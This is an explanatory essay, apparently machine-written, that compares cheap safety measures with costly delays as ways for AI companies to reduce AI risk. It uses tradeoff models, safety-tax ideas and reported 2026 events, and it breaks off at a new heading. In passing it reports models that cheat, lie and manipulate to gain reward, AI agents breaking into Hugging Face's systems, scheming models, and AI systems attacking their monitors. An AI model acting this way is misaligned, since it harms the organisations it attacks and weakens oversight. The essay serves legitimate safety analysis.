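# Cheap safety measures inside AI companies or pressure for costly ones: how to choose between two strategies for reducing AI risk

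## The two strategies and where the question comes from

A safety researcher has a year to spend on lowering the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. She could build a monitoring tool that reads AI systems' logs and flags suspicious behaviour. An AI company would adopt it next month because it would cost the company almost nothing. Or she could spend the year pressing the same company to delay its next model, which would cost it a great deal. People who work on AI safety disagree about which is the better use of her year, and one researcher who argued for cheap tools in 2025 had moved partway towards the other side by 2026.

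### Developers, misalignment and competition

A frontier developer, or developer for short, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. These companies sell access to some models and run others that nobody outside the company can use. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale.

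Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes serious harm by doing so. It arises because developers instil a model's aims through training, in part by rewarding it over many trials for passing tests, and the model can end up with aims different from those they had in mind. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

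Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

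Many people doubt such figures. Hindustan Times reported that some people see the warnings as marketing, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, regards the companies' calls for government intervention as requests for protection from competitors. The size of the risk matters to the researcher's choice, because someone who puts it near zero has little reason to ask any company for a costly step, while someone who shares Christiano's estimate may find a monitoring tool a small response.

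Competition makes safety expensive for a single company. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week a developer holds a model back, its rivals can release a better one and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all developers agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none of them wants to slow down first, because the company that does bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a recorded talk, called safety a common good for this reason and concluded that companies lack the incentive to invest enough in it. The blogger quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, used a formal model to show that safety tends to be higher when one actor has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched. This result follows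 from the model's assumptions, not from data about real companies, but it fits what people in the industry say about themselves.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the automation of AI research. Financial and legal concerns add to the pressure. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and both feared that an agreement among rivals to slow down would break antitrust law. Chinese start-ups with competitive models gave American executives another reason not to slow down. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company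 to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

None of this would matter much if the safest systems were also the most efficient. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an earlier essay on Arbital, argues that if people cannot always build systems that are both safe and efficient, they have to trade one against the other. One can then try to reduce the efficiency lost to safety, or try to get developers to accept a larger loss.

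### What the strategies ask for

The *cheap measures* strategy is to get developers to adopt safety measures that use little computing power and staff time and hardly slow anyone else's work. The *costly tradeoffs* strategy is to get developers to give up substantial speed, revenue or capability for safety, such as by delaying a training run or withholding a model. "Cheap" describes what a measure requires of the developer, not the researcher's effort. A tool that a company can install in an afternoon may have taken years of research. A senior employee might delay the company by a month with little effort, by raising a single objection at the right time.

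In 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez describes this as an expensive decision of a kind AI companies almost never make. Much of what developers do falls somewhere between a costly measure like this pause and a cheap one like a log-reading program. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security work, but we can't classify that delay as cheap or costly without knowing how long it lasted. The two strategies differ by degree, and people can disagree about which measures count as cheap.

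In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name, separates three things that safe development depends on: safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is) and capability restraint (the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it). Cheap measures mostly contribute to safety progress, while delays and withheld models mostly contribute to capability restraint. Risk evaluation serves both strategies, since an engineer can use an alarming test result to work out what to repair, and a campaigner can use the same result to demand a delay.

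### How Shlegeris's view changed

The question in its present form owes much to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI and how to reduce them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) complained that safety planning focused too much on a responsible developer with a comfortable lead over its rivals. He wanted more preparation for a worse case, in which only about ten employees at a company take misalignment seriously and they can take only measures that need few resources and annoy nobody. He thought it quite likely that some leading companies would be no more willing to act on safety than this if powerful AI came soon. He concluded that researchers should work now on techniques that need only a small budget, and that people outside the careless companies should produce exportable research, meaning safety research that another organisation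 can adopt with little effort.

Shlegeris returned to the subject in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a Redwood Research essay dated 8 June 2026. Most of the essay is about when it makes sense to think of a developer as having a limited budget for safety. Near the end, he writes that he is "less into this theory of change" (an account of how an activity is supposed to produce its result) than he was at the time of the earlier piece, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger tradeoffs.

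This was a shift of emphasis, since in the same passage he still called it reasonably likely that a few people implementing cheap techniques would be an important source of risk reduction. He did not argue for the shift at length. He came closest to explaining it earlier in the essay, where he worried that taking the companies' perspective had biased him towards thinking about how to use weak influence rather than how to bring about major changes. He said that he planned to write more, but no follow-up had turned up by late November 2026, so his reasons are still partly guesswork. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the shift, because the essay came out a month earlier.

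That attack did influence other people. By September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", some employees were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, six of them told The Irish Times. In November, some of the insiders who spoke to Mills wanted companies to stop training new models entirely, while others believed researchers could still find a technical solution.

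Some people go much further than Shlegeris, while others think the push for costly steps has already gone too far. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The essayist Scott Alexander also supports a global pause. But according to Mowshowitz, Alexander fears that telling companies and employees to stop regardless of what their rivals do will wreck companies' internal safety work, which everyone would depend on if there were no pause.

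### Where a person works and how much they ask for

Whether to push for cheap or costly safety measures is a separate question from whether to work at an AI company, since both employees and outsiders propose both kinds. Arguments about the first question often turn into arguments about the second because a person's position affects what she can easily do. An employee depends on her colleagues' goodwill and so has reason to propose measures that bother nobody, while a campaigner has no access to the company's systems and could not install a monitoring tool herself.

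| | Asks the developer to bear little cost | Asks the developer to bear a large cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Works inside the developer** | An engineer adds cheap monitoring of the company's own AI agents | A researcher threatens to resign unless the company postpones a launch |
| **Works outside the developer** | A nonprofit publishes a ready-made monitoring tool | A campaigner lobbies for a binding law that would restrict training |

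In the comments under *Ten people on the inside*, a reader drawing on experience at Google objected that almost any useful measure disrupts other people's work. He made a partial exception for projects like the engineer's, which monitor the models a company uses internally after the fact. He thought this would get in some people's way, but probably not by much.

The nearest real case to the researcher who threatens to resign is David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned in 2026 and said publicly that the industry's course was unacceptable. But his complaint was about the safety culture of AI companies, not a particular launch, and he made it after he had left, when he could no longer bargain by threatening to resign.

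Redwood Research itself develops safety tools from outside the AI companies. In May 2026, its researchers published a comparison of methods for controlling AI agents. Redwood Research notes that some of these methods are similar to features of Claude Code and Codex, the programming products of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Campaigners for a binding federal law have the hardest task. After the US elections of November 2026, Wiblin judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Outside groups have won smaller fights. In *Ryan Greenblatt’s quick takes*, Greenblatt describes how several of them got a moratorium on state AI bills removed, although companies such as Google,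 Meta and Amazon spent heavily on the other side. Removing the moratorium did not require anything of developers, but it left states free to pass laws that would.

Who counts as "inside" also depends on the company. An Anthropic employee who writes a tool for xAI to use is an outsider to xAI. Demands for a costly change can also come from inside and outside a company at once. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit, while journalists and advocates press from outside, because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. But employees can see what is worth asking for and whether the company has done it, as Redwood Research points out, and a regulator or a member of the public usually cannot.

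### What a comparison has to establish

For a given person, the strategies have to be compared by how much a year of that person's work on each would lower the risk, not by what each costs the developer. Withholding a model from sale can cost a company a fortune and leave the model running inside the company, and as the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's pause delayed it by weeks, yet the outside testers still could not tell whether Astra was safe, according to Rodriguez, and OpenAI released it anyway. The value of any delay depends on what the developer does with the time and whether a less careful rival uses it to catch up.

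Cheap measures need the same scrutiny. A commenter on Redwood Research's June essay worried that AI systems will attack the monitors as they get better at hacking, which could undo many of the gains from cheap techniques.

The comparison must also account for what would have happened without the person's effort. If the company's own engineers would have written the monitoring tool a few weeks later, the researcher contributed only those few weeks of monitoring. This also applies to costly steps. Rodriguez attributes OpenAI's pause to what the company discovered about its own model. If that discovery fully explains the pause, the pause is poor evidence that pressure works.

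The choice also depends on each strategy's odds of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool has an 80 per cent chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of winning a delay that would cut it by 5 points. The expected reduction is 0.08 points for the tool and 0.10 for the campaign. If the campaign's chance is only 1 per cent, its expected reduction falls to 0.05 points, below the tool's. Nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance by intuition, so the estimate has to rely on the record of what developers have conceded, to whom and under what circumstances.

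Finally, the two strategies may affect each other. An employee who threatens to resign may later find that nobody wants her monitoring tool, and a company with good monitoring may more easily argue that it doesn't need to delay. Evaluating each strategy in isolation would miss these effects, as well as differences between people. A gifted engineer who dislikes conflict and a well-connected lawyer could face the same facts and rightly choose different strategies.

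## A model of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness

Shlegeris compares the two strategies with a simple model. A developer deploying an AI system wants it to be useful and, to some degree, safe. The best combinations of safety and usefulness that present techniques allow form a Pareto frontier, along which the developer can gain safety only by losing usefulness. How far the developer goes towards the safe end of the frontier depends on its *safety budget*, the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up.

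According to the Redwood Research essay of June 2026, a person who wants more safety can either improve safety techniques or enlarge the safety budget. Improving techniques, for example by writing a better monitoring tool, pushes the frontier outwards, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety. Enlarging the budget, for example by campaigning for a delay, moves the developer along the existing frontier.

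The two strategies don't match the model exactly. Shlegeris counts even small concessions as budget, so persuading a company to install an existing tool technically increases its budget slightly. The cheap measures strategy takes a small budget as given and tries to get as much safety as possible from it.

### What the two quantities measure

Shlegeris offers several ways to define the loose terms "safety" and "usefulness". The most practical one defines usefulness as how fast the developer moves towards its goals, as a share of how fast it would move if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A safety measure might then be equivalent to a 20 per cent slowdown of all the developer's resources, including staff and computing power. This makes it possible to compare a monitoring program with a postponed training run.

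The page *aligning adds time* also measures the burden of safety in time. Readers can vote on the proposition that a careful project, one that keeps its chance of success above 25 per cent, would need at least 50 per cent longer than a project that cuts every corner, or two years longer if that is less. Taking 50 per cent longer means working at two-thirds of full speed, a slowdown of 33 per cent. Someone who accepts the proposition will not expect measures that slow a project by 1 per cent to be enough.

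Alternatively, one can define both quantities as risks. *Action risk* is the chance that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe through misaligned actions. *Inaction risk* is the chance that other people cause a catastrophe that the developer might have prevented by moving faster. Safety then means low action risk, and usefulness means low inaction risk. Under this definition, someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe has no reason to favour a delay that removes one point of action risk but adds two points of inaction risk. A percentage slowdown doesn't capture the added inaction risk, so anyone who uses that measure has to account for rivals separately.

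Researchers at Redwood have used another pair of definitions, in which safety is how well things go if the model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate) and usefulness is how well things go if it is not. A monitor that blocks suspicious actions increases safety but somewhat reduces usefulness, because it will sometimes block innocent ones.

A single number for usefulness also doesn't show what kind of loss the developer suffers. *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* separates how well a system performs its tasks, compared with rival systems, from how much it costs to build and run. For example, a monitor might double the cost of running a model without making its answers worse, while a training method might make the model less capable. A company short of computing power might refuse the monitor and accept the training method, while a company losing customers to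 a better model might do the opposite.

### The alignment tax

The idea is older than Shlegeris's model. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *alignment tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making AI aligned, compared with unaligned AI. It credits Christiano with a distinction much like Shlegeris's, between paying the tax, which takes a larger safety budget, and reducing it, which takes better techniques.

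But in the older picture, the level of safety is fixed and the question is how much usefulness a developer must give up to reach it, whereas Shlegeris fixes how much usefulness the developer will give up and asks how much safety that achieves. The difference matters if developers will never give up enough to reach the fixed level. In the older picture they have then failed, but in Shlegeris's they have still gained some safety, and it is worth asking how to gain more without giving up more usefulness.

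The Arbital essay on technical and social approaches roughly estimates how large an efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems society could handle. According to the essay, there is a good chance that society could handle a 10 per cent gap, but it probably could not handle a tenfold one, because the advantage compounds. In today's economy, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the owner's relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a few people investing in unsafe systems could soon become a major force in the world. Researchers would therefore gain most by raising safe systems from 10 to 90 per cent of the efficiency of unsafe ones. Going from 1 to 10 per cent would still leave too large a gap, and society could probably do without the step from 90 to 100. These figures are one person's guesses, and they concern a whole economy rather than a single company's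 decisions.

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* sets a stricter target, which is that the share of resources a safety method uses up should shrink towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. One argument for such a strict target is that people can easily tell whether a method uses extra resources but find it very hard to tell how much, so a researcher who settles for an overhead that is "probably acceptable" will tend to be too optimistic. The other is that the greater the overhead, the harder it is to get all competing developers to accept it.

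A safeguard that costs a lot per action may still be affordable if the developer rarely uses it. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* calculates that if a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive, but the developer applies it to only 0.1 per cent of actions, the total cost rises by about 10 per cent. Companies already do something similar when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. The paper's argument depends on being able to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and its author concedes that it would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks. A developer with a very small budget would also have to be much more selective. To keep the increase to 1 per cent, it could apply the same safeguard to only one action in 10,000.

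So far the tax has been a single number, but it can change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the required investment in safety as a function of capability. At one extreme are problems that people solve once and then handle with very little further effort, as engineers use error-correcting codes to deal with noisy signals. At the other are problems such as computer security, which keep getting harder as the technology develops, so defenders have to keep investing. Many problems have features of both.

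He then measures safety and capability by the resources that go into each, so the tax is the ratio of safety resources to capability resources. Weak technologies need little safety work, and mature ones need only a steady amount because the research into how to make them safe is finished. The tax typically peaks between these stages, when both the research and the safeguards need resources. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the difficulty of coordinating depends mostly on the height of this peak. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 per cent, but would have to be very serious if it reaches 1,000 times the resources spent on capability. A sudden peak is worse than a gradual one, since almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while after a big jump in capability. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

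He also draws contours, each showing the tax that would keep risk at a given level as capability grows. If we know how large a tax developers will accept, we can read off the risk they will run, which is the question Shlegeris poses with his model. The same tax can lie on a low-risk contour today and a high-risk one in two years. The success of a cheap measure on present models is therefore weak evidence that cheap measures will be enough at the peak.

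*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of a much narrower tradeoff, within a single AI model. A model represents information as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions in a space. Young assumes that these representations are linear and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the part of the space that carries capability. In the simplest case, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. The rate is zero when they are at right angles, a quarter when they are 60 degrees apart, and one when the safety direction lies entirely within the capability part. This could help explain why some training methods make a model less capable, but it doesn't cover the weeks a company loses to security work or a delayed launch.

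### A worked example

An invented example shows how techniques and budget combine. Suppose that a developer taking no precautions has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let *b* be the percentage slowdown it accepts and *k* the quality of its safety techniques. The remaining risk *R* is

R = 20% × exp(−k·b)

Because the function is exponential, each extra point of slowdown removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. With k = 0.06, that fraction is just under 6 per cent. The table compares this case with techniques twice as good.

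| Slowdown accepted (b) | Risk with k = 0.06 | Risk with k = 0.12 | Gain from doubling k, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 3.8 |
| 12% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

Better techniques add little safety when a developer will accept only a 1 per cent slowdown, because it hardly uses them. They also add little at 50 per cent, because the old techniques have already removed almost all the risk. The gain is largest where the old techniques halve the risk, which in this model takes a slowdown of just under 12 per cent. To halve the risk with a 1 per cent slowdown, *k* would have to be about 0.69, more than eleven times its starting value.

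Since *k* and *b* enter the formula only as a product, doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. The risk is 11.0 per cent with techniques twice as good at a 5 per cent slowdown, or with the old techniques at a 10 per cent slowdown. Under this formula, the better strategy depends on which factor a particular person can multiply more easily. At a company that accepts a 1 per cent slowdown, one determined manager might get it to 2 per cent, while doubling the quality of the techniques could take a research group years. At a company that already accepts 25 per cent, doubling the slowdown would mean working at half speed, so improving the techniques looks easier.

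This result depends on the shape of the curve. If the first few measures catch most of the problems, the real frontier is much steeper near zero than the exponential one. Suppose the first 1 per cent of slowdown removed a third of the risk, taking it from 20 to 13.3 per cent. That would be a larger reduction than a 5 per cent slowdown achieves in the table's first column. Two people who agree on everything else can disagree about cheap measures because they assume different shapes for this end of the curve.

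Some risk may also be beyond the reach of any cheap measure, for example if a model is good enough at hacking to defeat whatever monitors it. Suppose that 8 of the 20 points are of this kind. The formula becomes

R = 8% + 12% × exp(−k·b)

At a 25 per cent slowdown, the old techniques now leave a risk of 10.7 per cent and the better ones 8.6 per cent, and no improvement in *k* can bring it below 8. Perhaps only a drastic step, such as not training the model for a time, would remove those 8 points. If that step becomes possible at a slowdown of 30 per cent, better techniques are no longer interchangeable with a larger slowdown. With the old techniques, a campaign that moves the developer from a 5 to a 10 per cent slowdown lowers the risk by 2.3 points, while one that moves it from 25 to 30 per cent lowers the risk by 8.7 points, from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent. On these assumptions there is a strong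 case for pressing for one large concession rather than several small ones, if it has a realistic chance of success.

### Two developers that fit the model

The model assumes that the developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most relative to their cost. Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer for which this assumption is reasonable.

He calls one the *rushed reasonable developer*. It shares the safety-minded person's values and beliefs but has to keep moving, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks being caught would be disastrous. Such a developer will look for efficient measures without prompting. It will also make good use of evidence, so if it learns that scheming is more likely than it had thought, it can accept more risk from delay to guard against scheming. Shlegeris first used the model for this case and found it a healthy exercise, since staff at AI companies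 often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions.

It is less clear that anyone should press this developer to slow down further. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each point of slowdown adds 0.2 points of risk from a less careful rival. With *k* = 0.06 in the original formula, total risk is lowest, at 9.3 per cent, when the slowdown is about 30 per cent. A reasonable developer would already have slowed down that much, and pushing it to 50 per cent would raise total risk to 11.0 per cent. Shlegeris writes that a larger safety budget is good in this case as well as in the next one. That is true if the budget grows because the developer's constraints have eased, for instance because its lead has lengthened, but not if outsiders make the developer go slower than it should. Better techniques help either way. Doubling *k* lowers the best slowdown to about 21 per cent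 and total risk to 5.8 per cent.

The other developer cares much less about these risks, but people who do care have some leverage over it. Shlegeris's clearest example is an employee who can threaten to quit. The company will accept changes up to some fixed total burden, and the employee chooses which changes to ask for. Suppose it will accept a 5 per cent slowdown. The employee could ask for monitoring, which slows the company by 1 per cent and lowers risk by 3 points, and tighter security, which slows it by 4 per cent and lowers risk by 4 points. Or she could use up the whole allowance on a lengthy public report about each model, which lowers risk by 1 point. She will choose the first two, which together lower risk by 7 points. Both strategies work here as the model predicts, since a better monitor lets her reduce risk further within the same allowance, and more colleagues willing to quit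 would increase the allowance.

For this second developer, usefulness has to be redefined as whatever the developer's own decisions aim at, and safety as what the employee values. The two overlap because neither side wants an AI takeover. If the developer and the employee share values and disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is, evidence can persuade the developer to enlarge the budget without any threat, and the developer may even be grateful for it. Shlegeris doubts that the evidence will be that clear and expects developers to be able to discredit some of it.

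### Why the budget may move by itself

Shlegeris points out that a reasonable developer's safety budget can grow as the developer becomes more capable, although in the formula only persuasion or pressure can change it. If each extra bit of speed is worth less to a developer that is already fast, then making the developer more powerful in any way will lead it to increase that budget. Taken alone, this would be an argument for helping a careful company build stronger AI.

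He thinks the effect is weaker in practice than it first appears, because rivals pick up a company's advances from its products, from people they hire and from conversations at parties, or steal them by hacking. The rivals then speed up too, which leaves the company less of a lead to use for safety. If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, a more capable developer may also need a larger budget just to keep its risk the same.

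Better techniques can also shrink the budget. *Notes on risk compensation* opens with a well-known 1975 study reporting that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. It then models an AI company that decides how far to push capability by weighing the benefits of a more capable system against the chance that the system kills everyone. In the simplest version, the company regards a world without AI as no better than a catastrophe. If outside researchers double the amount of safety work, the company doubles capability, and the chance of survival stays the same. With the exponential curve the model uses, that chance is about 37 per cent for any amount of safety work.

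If the company prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, which the author presumes is more typical, the model's result is worse. With little safety work, the company holds back completely and everyone survives. More safety work makes going ahead worthwhile for the company, and the chance of survival falls.

These results assume that the benefits of capability grow without limit. If the benefits are limited, the author expects safety work to do harm at first and good later, as with aeroplanes. If planes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would have died in crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. The author does not claim to know how large this effect is for AI, but if it is at all large, *k* and *b* are not independent, and a researcher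 who doubles *k* should expect less benefit than the table shows.

### When the developer has to satisfy someone else

The model fails when a developer acts under pressure from a third party, such as a regulator, the public or its own poorly informed staff, whose beliefs or priorities differ from those of the safety-minded person. The company then chooses whatever satisfies the third party with the least loss of usefulness. In the invented example above, if a worried public notices only the report on each AI model, the company will use its 5 per cent on reports. It will slow down as much as before but reduce risk by one point instead of seven.

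Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. They weaken the idea of a budget more than that of better techniques, because the company no longer has a general fund that it will spend on the best available measure, so a campaigner who makes it more anxious to look safe does not necessarily make it safer.

The model would apply again if the law limited the risk of AI takeover that a developer could impose each year, because the developer would then have reason to look for the cheapest way to stay under the limit. Shlegeris considers such a law very unlikely. He expects companies to run risks of 10 or 20 per cent a year, which would seem insane to regulators, and he thinks a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a law does require companies to show that their risk is below some threshold, he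 therefore expects the problem to be inaccurate assessments rather than too high a threshold. This argument depends heavily on his estimate of the risk. Someone who expects risks of a fraction of a per cent could find such a limit workable, provided that risks that small can be measured.

Where the model fails, Shlegeris suggests two ways to proceed. One is to make the company keener to reduce risk, or at least to appear to, and then try to steer that motivation towards measures that work rather than safety theatre. The other is to campaign for particular actions, ranked by political feasibility, or how much effort it would take to get a company to carry them out. The cost to the company still counts, but it may matter less than whether the public can understand the demand, which groups like it and whether anyone can check that the company has complied.

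This affects which techniques are worth developing, since a measure that outsiders can demand and check may do more good than a more efficient one that they can't demand or check. A company under pressure may also carry out a measure without caring much whether it works. Partly for this reason, Shlegeris has favoured AI control, the study of safeguards meant to prevent catastrophe even if the model is misaligned. He thinks outsiders can test such safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

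## How much safety cost developers will bear, and how to tell

In the invented example above, better safety techniques remove far more risk at a developer that accepts a 12 per cent slowdown than at one that accepts 1 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two strategies needs at least a rough idea of how much a particular developer will give up for safety. Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt have each proposed a scale for this. The actions of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some evidence of where the two companies fall on these scales.

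### Two scales of willingness

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* distinguishes four regimes, the most cautious of which is the *safety case* regime, named after the documents in which engineers argue that a system is safe enough to use. If every developer worked to this standard, the risk from AI would be minimal. Shlegeris describes a developer that wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than a 5 per cent chance if the model tries pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. Together, the two figures limit how far the developer can rely on its model behaving well. If a model escapes only when it tries to, and succeeds in 5 per cent of cases, the developer meets the 1 per cent standard only if the chance that the model tries is below 20 per cent.

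The *rushed reasonable developer* from the model of the tradeoff is in too much of a hurry to meet such a standard. The *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at carrying out safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the *existential war* regime, the developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps a hostile nation or a group of AIs, and regards an AI takeover as no worse than losing. Shlegeris thinks such a developer should take far more risks.

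Shlegeris sometimes imagines that the ten concerned employees at a rushed unreasonable developer have 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure explained that ten researchers out of a thousand might expect 1 per cent, but could get more because some of their work, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models, is easy to justify on other grounds. The reader with experience at Google thought 0.3 per cent was more realistic, or 1 per cent for a well-chosen group, because the company will regard their work as less useful than its other research. He still thought they could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

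*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what to do at five levels of political will, meaning how much a developer or government is willing to give up to reduce AI risk. More political will brings more lead time, which is the time a careful project can spend on safety before competitors overtake it.

| Plan | Who is willing to bear costs | Lead time | What the plan consists of |
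|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Very little | Getting research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
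| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

In a *handoff*, a company lets AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, an average difference of 17 points per step on the scale. If he is right, moving up one step could reduce risk more than a great many monitoring tools would. But he also considers how likely each level of political will is, and concludes that people should mainly work on advancing Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. His percentages are personal judgements that nobody can check.

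Plan C roughly corresponds to the rushed reasonable developer and Plan D to the company with ten concerned employees, and the two differ greatly. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a proposal for a company following Plan C, assumes leaders who would slow down for several months while rivals are 1 to 12 months behind. By default, the company would stop raising its AIs' general capability once they could automate AI research, then spend most of its remaining lead making them trustworthy enough for a handoff. Even so, the proposal describes a misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome, and it predicts that companies will do something much less reasonable.

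They also consider a more drastic step, in which the leading company stops making its models more capable, lets a competitor overtake it, puts all its resources into safety and shares the results with whoever is ahead. They think this is quite unlikely to be politically feasible, because chief executives will push to stay in the lead. No developer has come close to doing this.

### Why expectations may be too high

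Shlegeris gives two reasons for his view that safety researchers plan too much for developers willing to bear serious costs, both about what people will say in public. The first is that an honest account of how little delay an AI company would tolerate would make it look reckless, and its employees don't want to do that.

People outside the companies feel awkward about discussing a future in which developers adopt only cheap measures. They worry that doing so would shift the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as respectable, and make cheap measures seem good enough. They also hope for the door-in-the-face effect, in which someone who has refused a large request becomes more likely to grant a smaller one. According to Shlegeris, high-assurance approaches such as safety cases therefore get more discussion than their likelihood deserves.

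This explains how public discussion could overstate companies' willingness to bear costs, but it doesn't show how willing they are. People who plan for low political will can also become too comfortable with the risk. After giving the talk published as *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris wrote that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI takeover is. That figure had come to feel comfortable because his own estimate had once been much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates still were. He added that plans like those he had described probably could not meet the safety standards that other researchers were working on.

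### What the companies' rules commit them to

A company's published safety framework is an obvious place to look for how much safety cost it will bear. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release, so the cost it will bear depends partly on its least careful rival. Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

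A critic can read both provisions as permission to race. But a rushed reasonable developer would sometimes think it right to break an unconditional pledge to pause, for example when a less careful rival was about to take the lead. If Anthropic is such a developer, dropping the pledge made its policy more honest. A company that only wanted to go faster would have made the same change, so readers can't tell from the wording which kind of company wrote it.

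Promises of resources are no more reliable. OpenAI's superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Another commenter on *Ten people on the inside* recalled that OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power to date, over four years, and then withdrew the offer. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks when circumstances change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on how the company updates it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

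Nobody could have predicted what developers did in 2026 from these texts. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after removing its pledge to pause, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models even though it had an escape clause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

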